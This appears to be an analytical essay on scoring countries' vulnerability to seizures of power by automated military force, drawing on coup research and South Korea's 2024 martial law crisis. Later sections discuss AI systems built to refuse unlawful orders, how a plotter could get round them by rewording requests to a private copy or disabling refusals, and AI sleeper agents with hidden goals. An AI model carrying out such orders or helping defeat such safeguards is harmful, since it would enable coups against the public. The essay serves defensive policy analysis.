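How much the choice of aggregation rule matters depends on the countries being scored. In July 2026, da Silva Vieira and colleagues, who were looking for a way to measure sustainable wellbeing, applied 13 aggregation methods to ten invented countries scored on carbon emissions, use of materials, life expectancy, education and income. They included extreme cases, such as a country that scores zero on both environmental measures and 0.93 on income, and another with perfect environmental scores and zero on everything else.

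They compared the resulting rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the countries in the same order. Nine of the methods fell into three clusters:

- **Averaging methods** are the plain average, a weighted average, the geometric mean and a mixture of plain and geometric means. Their rankings correlated between 0.81 and 0.98 with one another.
- **Limiting-factor methods** are the minimum, the midpoint between the minimum and the average, and an average of square roots. They correlated between 0.65 and 0.92 with one another, and between 0.64 and 0.86 with the averaging methods.
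- **Outranking methods** compare countries in pairs, and some let a very bad result on one measure exclude a country altogether. They correlated between 0.94 and 0.96 with one another.

The outranking methods correlated only 0.54 to 0.60 with the plain average, but 0.77 to 0.84 with the other three averaging methods. Their results therefore differ mostly from those of the plain average, although da Silva Vieira and colleagues take the lower correlations as evidence that pairwise comparison gives a different picture from averaging.

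The boundaries between the clusters are not sharp in other ways, too. An average of square roots gives the same ranking as the power mean with $p=0.5$, so it falls between the plain average and the geometric mean. Some of the published correlations also look too low. The paper's rankings for the plain average and the average of square roots differ only in the order of two neighbouring countries, which implies a correlation of 0.99, but the paper reports 0.86.

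The individual rankings are more informative than the coefficients. Three countries with fairly even scores moved by at most two places across the methods. The country with perfect environmental scores and nothing else came last under the plain average and fifth under an outranking method called PROMETHEE, which had no veto and gave the environment half the weight. The country with high income and no environmental protection came eighth under the plain average and ninth under the geometric mean, and the method with a veto excluded it. The methods' rankings differ most for countries with uneven scores, such as Country A.

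The ten invented countries can't show how often real countries would change places. They are few, they represent a single moment, and their contrasts may be sharper than those in real data. They also have no outcomes, such as later crises, that could show which ranking was the most accurate. The effect on a single real country can still be large, as when New Zealand dropped nine places in CORDA's index under a geometric mean. How many countries would drop like that in a seizure score depends on how many combine strong institutions with centralized control, which nobody has yet measured.

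## The view that one decisive factor sets the score

On the third view, Country A deserves little or no credit for its courts, newspapers and officers, because the group that commands its robots could take over without their help. Nobody seems to have built a seizure score this way. The case for doing so draws on Forethought's analysis of the threat and on older work about necessary conditions. The closest working example is an index of democracy.

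### Why plotters might stop needing people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, stall or tip off a journalist. As Forethought points out, this spreads power through society even where one person formally holds all of it.

Democratic safeguards depend on people to act on them. A judge who declares a decree void needs police officers to enforce the ruling. A newspaper that exposes a plot can't stop it, but its readers can strike, resign or protest. Professional norms make an officer less willing to join a coup. They also lead him to expect that his colleagues will stay out, which discourages him from acting first. Forethought cites both effects to explain why mature democracies rarely see even an attempted coup.

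Automated force could remove a ruler's dependence on other people's cooperation. A robot programmed to obey one person will carry out his illegal orders, and a strike achieves little if AI systems can do the strikers' work. After the seizure, the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped him. Judges might still issue rulings and newspapers might still publish, but they would not reach anyone whose cooperation the ruler still needed. This assumes that institutions have no other way to constrain the machines, such as software that blocks unlawful orders.

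The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* places the argument in a longer history. It repeats a standard account in which armoured horsemen favoured autocracies, while gunpowder later favoured states that could put large numbers of ordinary people in the field. Robot soldiers might favour autocracies again, because a government could then produce military power without being popular. One commenter objected that longbows, pikes and guns had convincingly challenged cavalry by about 1500, yet democracy had not followed. That is a fair objection to the history, but the argument about coups needs only the weaker claim that soldiers can refuse orders and some machines won't.

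### When the worst component is the score

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two ways separate efforts can combine. In his weakest-link case, each resident of a low-lying island builds a stretch of the sea wall. The water comes in over the lowest stretch, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. In his best-shot case, several batteries fire at one incoming missile. A single hit destroys it, so only the best shot counts.

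If a country is only as protected as its weakest safeguard, Country A scores 0.10, its lowest component. If any one good safeguard is enough to stop a plot, A scores 0.95, its highest. Country B scores 0.65 either way.

The political scientist Gary Goertz dealt with a similar choice in *Social Science Concepts* (2006), a book about how to define and measure things like democracy. Suppose fair elections and civil liberties are both necessary for democracy. A country's democracy score should then be the lower of its scores on the two, because more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. If either alone were enough, the score should be the higher of the two. Goertz criticised researchers who define a concept by necessary conditions and then measure it by adding up the parts.

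The argument from lost cooperation does imply that divided control is necessary for safety, at least where a country has a lot of automated force. It doesn't imply the same about the other three components. A country that scores 0.10 on press freedom and 0.90 on everything else has the same minimum as Country A, although a plotter there would still need many people to go along. Someone who accepts the argument therefore shouldn't take the minimum of all four scores. A better match is

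$$S=\min(\text{control},\ \text{average of the three institutional scores})$$

Country A still gets 0.10. A country with no free press but perfect scores on everything else gets 0.67, whereas the plain minimum would give it zero.

The control score needs its own weakest-link rule, because a country's safety depends on its most dangerous potential plotter. Suppose the president and nine generals each command a tenth of the robots, but one company wrote the software for 80% of them. If the company's chief executive could give those robots secret orders, dividing command among the president and generals would offer little protection. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several providers, so that no single provider's systems would be enough for a coup. It adds that this fails if all the providers rely on AI from the same project.

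### When control passes a limit

An index builder can also treat centralized control of AI as pass or fail, with a limit above which a plotter no longer needs other people. The other components describe the country's safety reasonably well below that limit but hardly count above it.

Forethought's advice on military AI fits this view because it limits what any one person can direct, rather than asking governments to spread control as evenly as possible. The limit could be low, since past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has a few hundred to a thousand soldiers, so three would make up about 1 to 3% of an army of 100,000. A military could therefore keep most of its human soldiers and still have enough robots for a coup.

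The earlier example of a plot that collapses if any one commander refuses shows how the change might happen. Suppose the plot needs 20 units, each human commander has a 10% chance of refusing, and robots that the plotter controls directly replace the units one by one.

| Automated units under the plotter | Human commanders still needed | Chance that at least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 88% |
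| 10 | 10 | 65% |
| 15 | 5 | 41% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% |
| 20 or more | 0 | 0% |

The protection shrinks gradually as the plotter gains units, and is gone once the plotter has 20. Over that range, the decline looks more like partial offsetting than a sudden drop. But if the whole military has 200 units, the entire decline happens while the plotter's share rises from zero to 10%, so it would look very much like a sudden drop on a scale that ran from no robots under one person to all of them.

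The cap introduced earlier is one way to apply this. With $\bar{x}$ for the plain average, $c$ for the control score, $t$ for the limit and $k$ for the cap, the rule is

$$S=\begin{cases}\bar{x} & \text{if } c\ge t\\ \min(\bar{x},k) & \text{if } c<t\end{cases}$$

The table compares this cap with two simpler rules, setting both $t$ and $k$ at 0.20.

| Rule | Country A | Country B | Country A if its institutional scores all fell to 0.10 | Fully divided control, no working institutions |
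|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of all four | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Control score alone | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Average with a cap | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Using the control score alone is a mistake because it gives a perfect result to the country with no working institutions. The cap avoids this because a country with a good control score can still get a poor overall score.

The word "enough" can make the threshold view true by definition. If centralized control means having enough robots to seize power, then a group that has it can seize power, whatever the judges do. A useful score has to define the threshold by facts that inspectors could check before a coup, such as how many armed robots one person controls and what nearby forces could oppose them. Whether courts still protect a country above that threshold is then a factual question, and the threshold view could be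 wrong.

### Cutoffs in the Bertelsmann Transformation Index

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, publishes the Transformation Index (BTI), which uses both an average and a set of cutoffs. It covers 137 countries that do not yet have a fully consolidated democracy and market economy. Experts rate each country from 1 to 10 on 49 indicators, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Codebook for Country Assessments* (2024). Eighteen of these indicators concern politics and fall under five headings, and a country's political score is the average of its scores on the five headings.

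The foundation counts a country as a democracy only if it meets a minimum on each of seven measures, including the fairness of elections, freedom of expression and whether elected leaders have effective power to govern. A country that falls short on any one of them counts as an autocracy, whatever its average score.

The 2026 edition reclassified Serbia from a democracy to a moderate autocracy (European Western Balkans, *Serbia classified as moderate autocracy, other WB countries as defective democracies*, 2026). Our World in Data explains that a moderate autocracy lacks the minimum features of democracy but may have other broadly democratic ones. Donner, Hartmann and Plate (2026), in *Repression meets resistance*, report that after serious manipulation, elections in Serbia and Georgia no longer met minimum democratic standards. Bertelsmann Stiftung's country report on Serbia describes pressure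 on public employees, vote-buying, and organisers who bused in voters from elsewhere to influence local results. Serbia's election score fell from 6 to 5.

Serbia's average shows how much high scores can offset low ones when the cutoffs are ignored. The country scores 8.5 for "stateness", which includes control of territory and basic administration. That helps to make up for a 4.0 on political participation and a 3.0 on the stability of democratic institutions, and the five headings average 5.18. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Resilience Tested* (2026), this is better than the global average. Elections are one of four indicators under one of the five headings, so losing a point on them lowered the political score by only 0.05, but under the cutoffs it was enough to classify Serbia as an autocracy.

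But the average and the cutoffs give similar results for Serbia. It ranks 61st on the political score, and Donner and colleagues count 60 democracies, so a cutoff on the average would have put the border in about the same place. Serbia also missed more than one of the seven minimums, because its scores for free expression and for effective power to govern both dropped to 3. When a country's scores fall together, the choice of rule hardly matters. Country A is a harder case because only one of its scores is low.

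Failing any one of the index's seven cutoffs can make a country an autocracy, but in practice the election cutoff comes close to deciding the classification alone. Donner and colleagues report that elections fail to meet minimum standards in 54% of the 137 countries, or about 74, while 77 countries are autocracies. At most about three autocracies can therefore have passed on elections and failed on something else.

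Effective power to govern seems like a measure worth borrowing for a seizure score. It measures whether soldiers, clergy, business leaders or others can veto what elected leaders decide. The Bertelsmann Foundation's *The Erosion of Democracy in Developing and Transition Countries* describes Turkey as an "enclave democracy" in the years when a military council held a veto.

But the measure covers whether anyone can overrule elected leaders, and a president who personally commands every armed robot may have nobody who can overrule him. If he won a fair election, his country could still get a 10. Serbia's score fell from 7 to 3 while, by Bertelsmann Stiftung's own account, President Vučić controlled the government, parliament and judiciary. It probably fell because the question concerns *democratically* elected leaders, and Serbia's elections no longer qualified. A seizure score would need a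 separate measure of how much force any one person can direct.

### What a minimum leaves out

Under the minimum rule, Country A could lose nearly all of its judicial independence, falling from 0.95 to 0.15 on limits on the executive, and still score 0.10. Making its press freer would not change the score either. This makes the rule a poor guide for following a country over time. Two countries could also get the same score despite treating judges and journalists very differently.

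A defender can reply that the minimum is meant to work this way. If one group can take over at will, a government shouldn't be able to raise its score through easier changes before it deals with that group's control. This seems right about incentives, but it doesn't show that the other improvements are worthless.

They could matter by making attempts less likely. The chance of a seizure in a given year is

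$$P(\text{seizure})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success if attempted})$$

Suppose attempts to seize power in Country A would succeed 90% of the time but occur in only 1% of years, because political culture and the fear of exposure discourage most people who could try. In Country B, attempts occur in 5% of years and succeed 20% of the time. The yearly risk of a successful seizure is then 0.9% in A and 1.0% in B. These numbers are invented, but they show that A could be about as safe as B even if its institutions did nothing once an attempt had begun.

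One reply is that a vulnerability score should describe what would happen if someone tried to seize power, since a single election or promotion can put a much more ambitious person in charge of the robots. The other is that centralized control would make an attempt more likely, as well as more likely to succeed. Forethought suggests that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they were in a position to succeed. A's 1% would then be hard to sustain, because it would depend on the restraint of people who could take power whenever they liked.

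Whether one factor should set the score depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it measures a country's exposure to a determined plotter, ignoring the other factors is defensible once control of AI is centralized beyond some level. This is probably not defensible if it measures the yearly chance of a seizure, and the score should then give institutions at least some credit.

### How small errors become large jumps

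With the cap described above, Country A would score 0.20 if inspectors put its control score at 0.19, but 0.74 if they put it at 0.21, because the cap would no longer apply. Nobody could measure control over automated force that precisely. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a country whose true control score is 0.25 would be rated low enough to trigger the cap about three times in ten.

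The BTI has the same difficulty with far better data. Its codebook describes only four levels for each indicator, at 10, 7, 4 and 1. For elections, a 7 means that the authorities conduct them properly, with some constraints on fairness, and a 4 means serious irregularities in the voting and the count. The border between democracy and autocracy lies between 5 and 6, and the codebook describes neither score. An expert must decide whether a country is slightly better than a 4 or slightly worse than a 7, and the country's classification can depend on that decision.

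Bertelsmann Stiftung uses several rounds of review to make such judgments consistent. A second expert rates every country without seeing the first expert's scores, regional coordinators compare neighbouring countries, and a further round compares the regions before a board approves the final numbers. Mistakes can still occur after these checks. Our World in Data had to correct the index's classification of some countries for 2021 because the published variable listed democracies as autocracies and vice versa.

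Kasuya (2021) observes that the question of where to put a cutoff has received only minor attention, despite decades of work on measuring democracy. Researchers setting a cutoff for elections can at least compare many countries on both sides of it. There are no past seizures by automated force to study, so anyone building the score would have to argue from evidence such as the size of the units that carried out earlier coups.

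Supporters of a cutoff can answer that a false alarm leads only to some embarrassment for a government and an inspection of its command system, while a missed warning could lead to the end of constitutional government. That is a reason to set the cutoff where it errs toward false alarms, though frequent ones would eventually lead people to ignore the score. A builder can also publish the control score next to the overall one, so that readers can see when a country is close to the cutoff, or replace the sudden change at the cutoff with a steep but gradual one.

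### Whether control is the right factor

A rule with one decisive factor does the most damage when its builder picks the wrong factor. Forethought describes several ways to seize power that a check on the state's own robots would miss. A company could use its factories and general-purpose robots to secretly build an army of small drones. Hackers could take over military systems with a sound chain of command. A head of state could use exclusive access to AI for political strategy, surveillance and propaganda, and remove the checks on his power without deploying armed robots. Conventional methods still work too. In the same analysis, Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

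Whoever builds the score could close some of these gaps by measuring control better. Forethought advises overseers to judge a factory or a group of robots by what it could become, not by its official purpose. By that standard, a company's drone factory belongs in the control score even if it currently makes delivery drones. Better measurement of control would not capture the political route to power, which runs through courts, elections and the press. That route is a good reason to let control lower a country's score but never raise it above what the country's institutions justify.

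A deeper objection is that robots may be able to seize a country but struggle to hold it. In the comments on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one reader argued that the hard part of any occupation is convincing people that the government is legitimate, and that no number of robots could protect mines from a truly hostile population unless the robots' owner was willing to kill or displace the people. Another replied that a ruler whose robots dig the ore and build more robots doesn't need the population's consent. A third said the disagreement depends on the willingness to kill.

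If the first reader is right, a country's real protection is its rulers' dependence on its people, and a score based on who commands the robots uses the wrong decisive factor. This objection applies more strongly to claims about permanent dictatorship than to a seizure score. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, and a group could hold a capital that long without anyone's consent. Still, plotters who expected to lose the country within a year would have less reason to attempt a seizure.

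A builder who is unsure which factor is decisive could set several limits, as the BTI does, and let a failure on any of them cap the score. For example, a country's score might be capped if one group controlled too many robots or if its courts had stopped functioning. Each added limit catches another kind of danger but also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of seven limits had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a country that was sound on all seven would still fail at least one about 30% of the time.

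## Do institutions still restrain force when it is automated?

Whether Country A's institutions deserve credit depends on how they restrain a plotter. If they work mostly because soldiers hesitate to act against judges and legislators, that protection disappears when machines replace the soldiers. If they restrain armed force in some other way, their protection may survive automation. The best evidence comes from successful and failed coups by people, including South Korea's well-documented failed coup in December 2024.

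### Why soldiers' expectations matter

In *Seizing Power* (2014), an influential account of how coups succeed, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem. Others had treated it as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that everyone in a coup wants to do what the others are doing, so each person acts on a guess about everyone else. An officer may detest the plotters and still join them because he thinks the rest of the army will.

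Singh studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers who had lived through several in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of them said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They backed whoever seemed likely to win, out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers. Plotters therefore try to capture the main broadcaster early and announce that they have already won, which can win over enough officers for the coup to succeed. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side spread the story that officers were deserting them. The plotters called off an attack on parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey.

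Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Support for the July 1944 plot in Germany collapsed once officers learned that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in 1936, a rising by more than a thousand soldiers failed after the emperor ordered his generals to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

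These cases show more ways to sway an army. But the first two worked by changing what soldiers were willing to do, and a crowd around a tank relies at least partly on the crew's reluctance to drive through it. Robots don't have soldiers' concerns about their careers or about what other regiments will do.

Automation could also change how the remaining human officers behave. Suppose a country has ten units, and two of their commanders would never join a coup. The other eight would join only if enough units already had. The first needs two units to have joined, the second needs three, and so on up to the eighth, who needs nine. Nobody is willing to go first, so the plot fails. If the plotter replaces the two unwilling commanders' units with robots, those count as the first two units. The first waiting officer then joins, followed by the second, until all ten units are in. Automating only a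 fifth of the force is enough to remove the protection that the other officers' hesitation provided.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, during a long conflict with an opposition that controlled the National Assembly. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so lawmakers could undo the decree if they managed to meet.

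The Constitutional Court's verdict, translated as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, describes how Yoon tried to stop the lawmakers. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to enter the main building. Yoon told the commander of the army's special forces, among others, to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. The national police chief ordered a complete blockade, and some lawmakers had to climb over the wall.

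The Assembly voted 190 to 0 at 01:02 to demand an end to martial law, according to Prospect's *How ordinary people stopped a coup in South Korea*. The troops withdrew soon afterwards, and the Cabinet lifted the decree about six hours after Yoon declared it.

Several top commanders had gone along with him. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five of them to prison terms of nine to 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Their offences included sending troops to the Assembly and the National Election Commission and organising teams to arrest politicians.

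Most of the known hesitation came from below the commanders or from outside their chain of command. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the helicopters needed to cross Seoul's airspace, refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. The helicopters arrived about 40 minutes late, at 23:40. A lieutenant colonel with orders to drag out lawmakers and disperse the crowd did as little as he could. The army's First Corps stayed put after its legal director advised that the order was illegal, although other corps sent troops. The police chief who had sent officers to the Assembly did not help to arrest anyone there.

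At the election commission, soldiers took staff members' phones and filmed the computer systems but left without the servers. The legal director of the counterintelligence command and all six of her colleagues had objected to seizing the servers. The Korea Times (2024) reported that one lawmaker credited members of the unit who in effect refused their orders.

Some of these stories are still in dispute. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun received an order to remove lawmakers and, in Won's account, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. In 2025 he was one of four officers due to receive a medal for resisting improper orders, according to Asia Business Daily. In August 2026 prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that prosecutors accuse him of telling units to bring batons and move towards the Assembly, and of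 not immediately withdrawing them when the order to remove lawmakers came. His lawyers say he was stalling on purpose, and an earlier special prosecutor had accepted something close to that. Officers choose stalling partly because it is ambiguous, which lets them claim afterwards that they supported whichever side won.

The courts acted later. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty on appeal, and *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) gives 26 January 2027 as the verdict date. In a separate case, Yoon received a 30-year sentence for ordering drones into North Korea to provoke a response and create a pretext for martial law. An appeals court cut that sentence to 23 years on 4 December 2026 (The Korea Times,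 *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

### Which restraints needed reluctant soldiers

Observers emphasize different reasons the attempt failed. GIGA, a German research institute, writes that institutional pushback blocked it. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes disobedience by lower-ranking soldiers as crucial. The Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties by the military and police".

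The court's version seems the most plausible, because the vote and the soldiers' reluctance depended on each other. The vote gave every soldier a lawful reason to leave and, in Singh's terms, showed them all at the same time which side was likely to win. But lawmakers could hold it only because enough of them got in and nobody cleared the chamber. The helicopters arrived 82 minutes before the vote, and despite the delay, troops determined to empty the building could probably have done so in that time.

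| Restraint | What it needed from people | If machines had replaced the troops |
|---|---|---|
| The Assembly's power to end martial law | Troops who let members vote and then accepted the result | Works only if the machines treat the vote as binding |
| Clearance to fly over Seoul | An officer outside the plot who could say no | Survives if aircraft cannot fly without it |
| Military lawyers' objections | Commanders or units who listened | Lost, unless the machines apply legal limits themselves |
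| Crowds outside the Assembly | Soldiers unwilling to hurt them | Lost, unless the machines have firm limits on harming civilians |
| Criminal trials | A failed coup, and police able to make arrests | Too late if the coup succeeds |

The flight clearance is the most interesting of these. The plotters depended on both Colonel Kim and the soldiers in the helicopters, but they needed Kim's consent and the soldiers' help. Machines can replace someone's help, but plotters would still need someone's consent if the machines won't move without it.

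The trials are strong evidence that the judiciary is independent, but only weak evidence that judges can stop a coup in progress. Even after the coup failed, Yoon used the presidential security service to resist arrest. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that his seven-year sentence for this and related offences is now final. The guards did not keep him out of custody permanently, but if they had been robots under his sole command, the authorities could have enforced a warrant only with enough force to overcome them.

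South Korea has since started to change its rules. Soldiers and police will need the speaker's consent to enter the parliamentary compound, even under martial law (Michigan Public, 2025). *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the defence ministry is also considering rules that would let soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them. A right to refuse would offer no protection if robots replaced the soldiers. The consent rule could still restrain the robots, but only if their designers made them require the speaker's consent before entering the compound.

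### Five commanders and one system

Suppose a plot needs all of five commanders, and each has a 30% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that they all obey is

$$0.3^5\approx0.0024$$

or 0.24%. If one AI system runs all five units and has the same 30% chance of obeying, the plot gets its force 30% of the time, more than 120 times as often. The system is no more obedient than a typical commander. The whole difference comes from needing one yes instead of five.

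Singh's account suggests that this exaggerates the change, because commanders watch one another and don't decide independently. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the plotters manage to look like winners, in which case each commander obeys with probability 0.9. Otherwise, each obeys with probability 0.1. Each commander still obeys 30% of the time overall, but the chance that all five do is now

$$0.25\times0.9^5+0.75\times0.1^5\approx0.15$$

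Replacing these commanders with one system doubles the chance from 15% to 30%. That is a much smaller loss, because people who follow one another's lead already behave a little like a single system. In Seoul, all five convicted commanders obeyed far enough to receive long sentences. The orders failed at the next step, when they reached many more people, some of whom had professional reasons to refuse whatever their superiors did.

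The 30% also means something different for a machine. A commander who hears about a plot may report it, so a plotter can't safely keep asking. A plotter with private access to a copy of the system could try different wordings until one worked. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 97% of the time. If the system always gave the same answer, the plotter could find out in advance whether it would carry out the coup, which plotters in Singh's account never know about their army.

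### Two routes to a seizure

A plotter can seize power in a country by more than one route, but must complete every step on at least one of them. For simplicity, suppose there are two routes with two steps each. In the first step, the control step, the plotter gains command of enough force and tries to use it. In the second, the institutions that could stop the attempt fail. The numbers below are invented chances over, say, ten years.

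| Route | Control step | Institutions fail | Chance of a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human force | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Automated force | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |

If the two routes are independent, the total risk is

$$1-(1-0.001)(1-0.040)\approx0.041$$

Almost all of it comes from the automated route. Reforms therefore have very different effects depending on where they apply.

| Change | Total risk |
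|---|---|
| None | 4.10% |
| Halve institutional failure on the human route | 4.05% |
| Eliminate institutional failure on the human route | 4.00% |
| Halve the control step on the automated route | 2.10% |
| Halve institutional failure on the automated route | 2.10% |
| Cut institutional failure on the automated route to 0.04 | 0.30% |

Better training for officers mostly reduces the risk of a coup by human soldiers. Even if it made such a coup impossible, the total risk of a seizure would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point, because few plotters would rely on human soldiers. A score that gave the country a large bonus for this training would overstate how much it lowers the risk.

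The arithmetic doesn't make control more important than institutions, though, because halving either one has the same effect on the automated route. The disagreement is over whether a country's courts, legislature or press can lower the 0.80.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

One way to reduce the risk would be to design AI systems to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government work, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional or criminal law. Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and co-authors think this is no longer necessary because AI systems can now read and reason about laws in their original wording.

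If such refusals cut the 0.80 to 0.04, the total risk would drop to about 0.3%. These machines could even be better than soldiers, because they would not switch to the plotters' side when the plotters seemed likely to win. A legislature that voted to end martial law could then stop an army of robots as effectively as South Korea's legislature stopped the troops in Seoul.

It is less clear how such a system would have handled that night. The decree itself was a harder case than dragging lawmakers out of the chamber to prevent a vote. Yoon still says the decree was a legitimate use of his powers, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on it. In the North Korea case, both courts agreed that he acted criminally, but the appeals court read the offence of benefiting the enemy more narrowly than the lower court had. A machine would have only minutes to decide, so what it does when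 in doubt may matter more than its skill at legal reasoning. It could follow Colonel Kim's simple rule that nobody flies without a clear reason, although this would sometimes delay a lawful operation in a real emergency.

A law-following machine can also be wrong about the facts. Colonel Cho's lawyers say he believed he was taking part in an unannounced counter-terrorism drill. A machine that gets its maps and messages from the plotter could storm a parliament while following the law as far as it could tell. Refusals offer even less protection against a leader who first packs the courts, because the orders may then be formally lawful.

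Pressure during development could weaken the rule before a crisis tests it. Forethought describes a scenario in which a military rushes to buy robots while the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. The system then carries out some illegal orders, even though nobody gave it a hidden goal. Someone could also tamper with a system deliberately. Researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents", which behave well until they get a chance to pursue a hidden goal.

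There seems to be no public test of how reliably an armed system would refuse an illegal order from its own commander-in-chief. The 0.04 is therefore a target, and its weak point is the chance that the plotter can switch the refusals off. If that chance is 25%, institutions fail on the automated route with probability

$$0.25+0.75\times0.04=0.28$$

and the total risk is about 1.5%, five times the figure with reliable refusals. At that point, further improvement in the system's legal judgment would achieve little. Most of the remaining risk would come from whoever controls its software.

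### Orders that need several approvals

The other proposal, multi-party authorization, leaves the judgment to people. The machines act only after several officials approve, which restores some of the protection that existed when a plotter needed several commanders to cooperate. Suppose each of five officials has a 30% chance of approving an unlawful order and a 95% chance of approving a lawful one, independently of the others.

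| Approvals needed | Unlawful order goes through | Lawful order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.24% | 77% |

Requiring four of five approvals gives a failure rate close to the 0.04 in the model and rarely blocks a lawful order. Requiring all five is much safer against plotters but would block almost a quarter of lawful orders, which few generals would accept in a war.

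As with the commanders, these figures hold only if the officials decide independently. If there is again a 25% chance that the plotters look likely to win, and the officials respond as the commanders did, an unlawful order would get four approvals about 23% of the time instead of 3.1%. The choice of officials could therefore matter more than their number. Requiring approval from five generals who owe their posts to the president adds little protection over requiring it from one. South Korea's rule about the speaker is more promising in this respect because it gives a veto to someone from another branch of government.

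The system itself also has to enforce the requirement for several people's approval. If a regulation demands four signatures but the robots will respond to one password, officials can't stop the robots by refusing to sign. Someone also has to maintain the technical lock, and a company or official who can replace the software may be able to remove it. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards before seizing power, but it argues that no one could remove technically enforced terms of service and government oversight alone. That is plausible when several independent bodies maintain a safeguard, but much less so when it depends on a single supplier.

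Required approvals already raise a country's control score, so an index builder shouldn't count them again as institutional strength. The same applies to robots' reliable refusals, since a group that can't get the robots to carry out a coup doesn't have centralized control in the relevant sense.

### When each view is right

With small risks, the total in the two-route model is roughly

$$R\approx c_hf_h+c_af_a$$

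where $c$ is the chance of the control step, $f$ is the chance that institutions fail, and the subscripts stand for human and automated force. The three views of offsetting make different assumptions about what strong institutions do to $f_a$.

Institutions can make up for centralized control, as the first view holds, if they are a separate obstacle on every route. Better institutions then lower both $f_h$ and $f_a$, and halving both would cut the total from 4.1% to 2.0%. In the Seoul case, the flight clearance would have to apply to robots as well as helicopters, and the robots would have to obey the Assembly's vote. A plain average would still not match the model exactly, because the model multiplies the chances along each route.

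The middle view fits a country whose institutions only slightly obstruct the automated route. A free press might expose some plots before anyone orders the robots to act. If the reforms that halved $f_h$ also lowered $f_a$ from 0.80 to 0.72, the total risk would fall to about 3.6%. The institutions would deserve some credit, but far less than in a country that still relied on soldiers.

The third view is right if at least one route has no institutional obstacle that works without human helpers. $f_a$ then stays close to 1 however good the courts are, and the control step sets a minimum for the total risk. Most of the obstacles that stopped Yoon's troops would not have blocked such a route. A country with many armed robots, a single commander and no working refusal or approval mechanisms is in this position.

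## Do strong institutions keep control of automated force divided?

Institutions such as courts and the press may be able to do little once one person commands a country's robots, but they might prevent that from happening. A legislature can refuse to pay for robots that answer to a single office. A court can strike down an order that merges separate commands, and a newspaper can expose a plan to centralize control before the robots arrive. Armies take years to buy equipment, so judges who are too slow to stop a coup may still have time to influence who controls the robots.

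If strong institutions reliably keep control of automated force divided, few countries will look like Country A, and those that do will soon change. The choice of aggregation rule would then matter less, because the rules give different results mainly for countries with very uneven scores.

### What prevention could be worth

The control score already includes past success in dividing control, so Country A's institutions could earn extra credit only if they might still divide control in the future.

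Let $s$ be the yearly chance of a seizure while control is centralized, and $d$ the yearly chance that institutions manage to divide it. The chance that the seizure comes first is roughly

$$\frac{s}{s+d}$$

If $s$ is 1% and $d$ is 20%, this comes to about 5%, compared with 33% if $d$ is only 2%. Good institutions could therefore cut the eventual risk by a factor of seven, even without making any given attempt less likely to succeed. This is probably the best argument for giving Country A some credit for its courts.

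But the argument depends on $d$ being high, and the rarity of Country A's profile would not prove that it is. A country stops fitting the profile when a court breaks up command of the robots, but also when the group in command closes the court. If $s$ were large and $d$ were zero, the profile would still be rare, because most countries that fit it would soon suffer a seizure.

### What armed forces have automated

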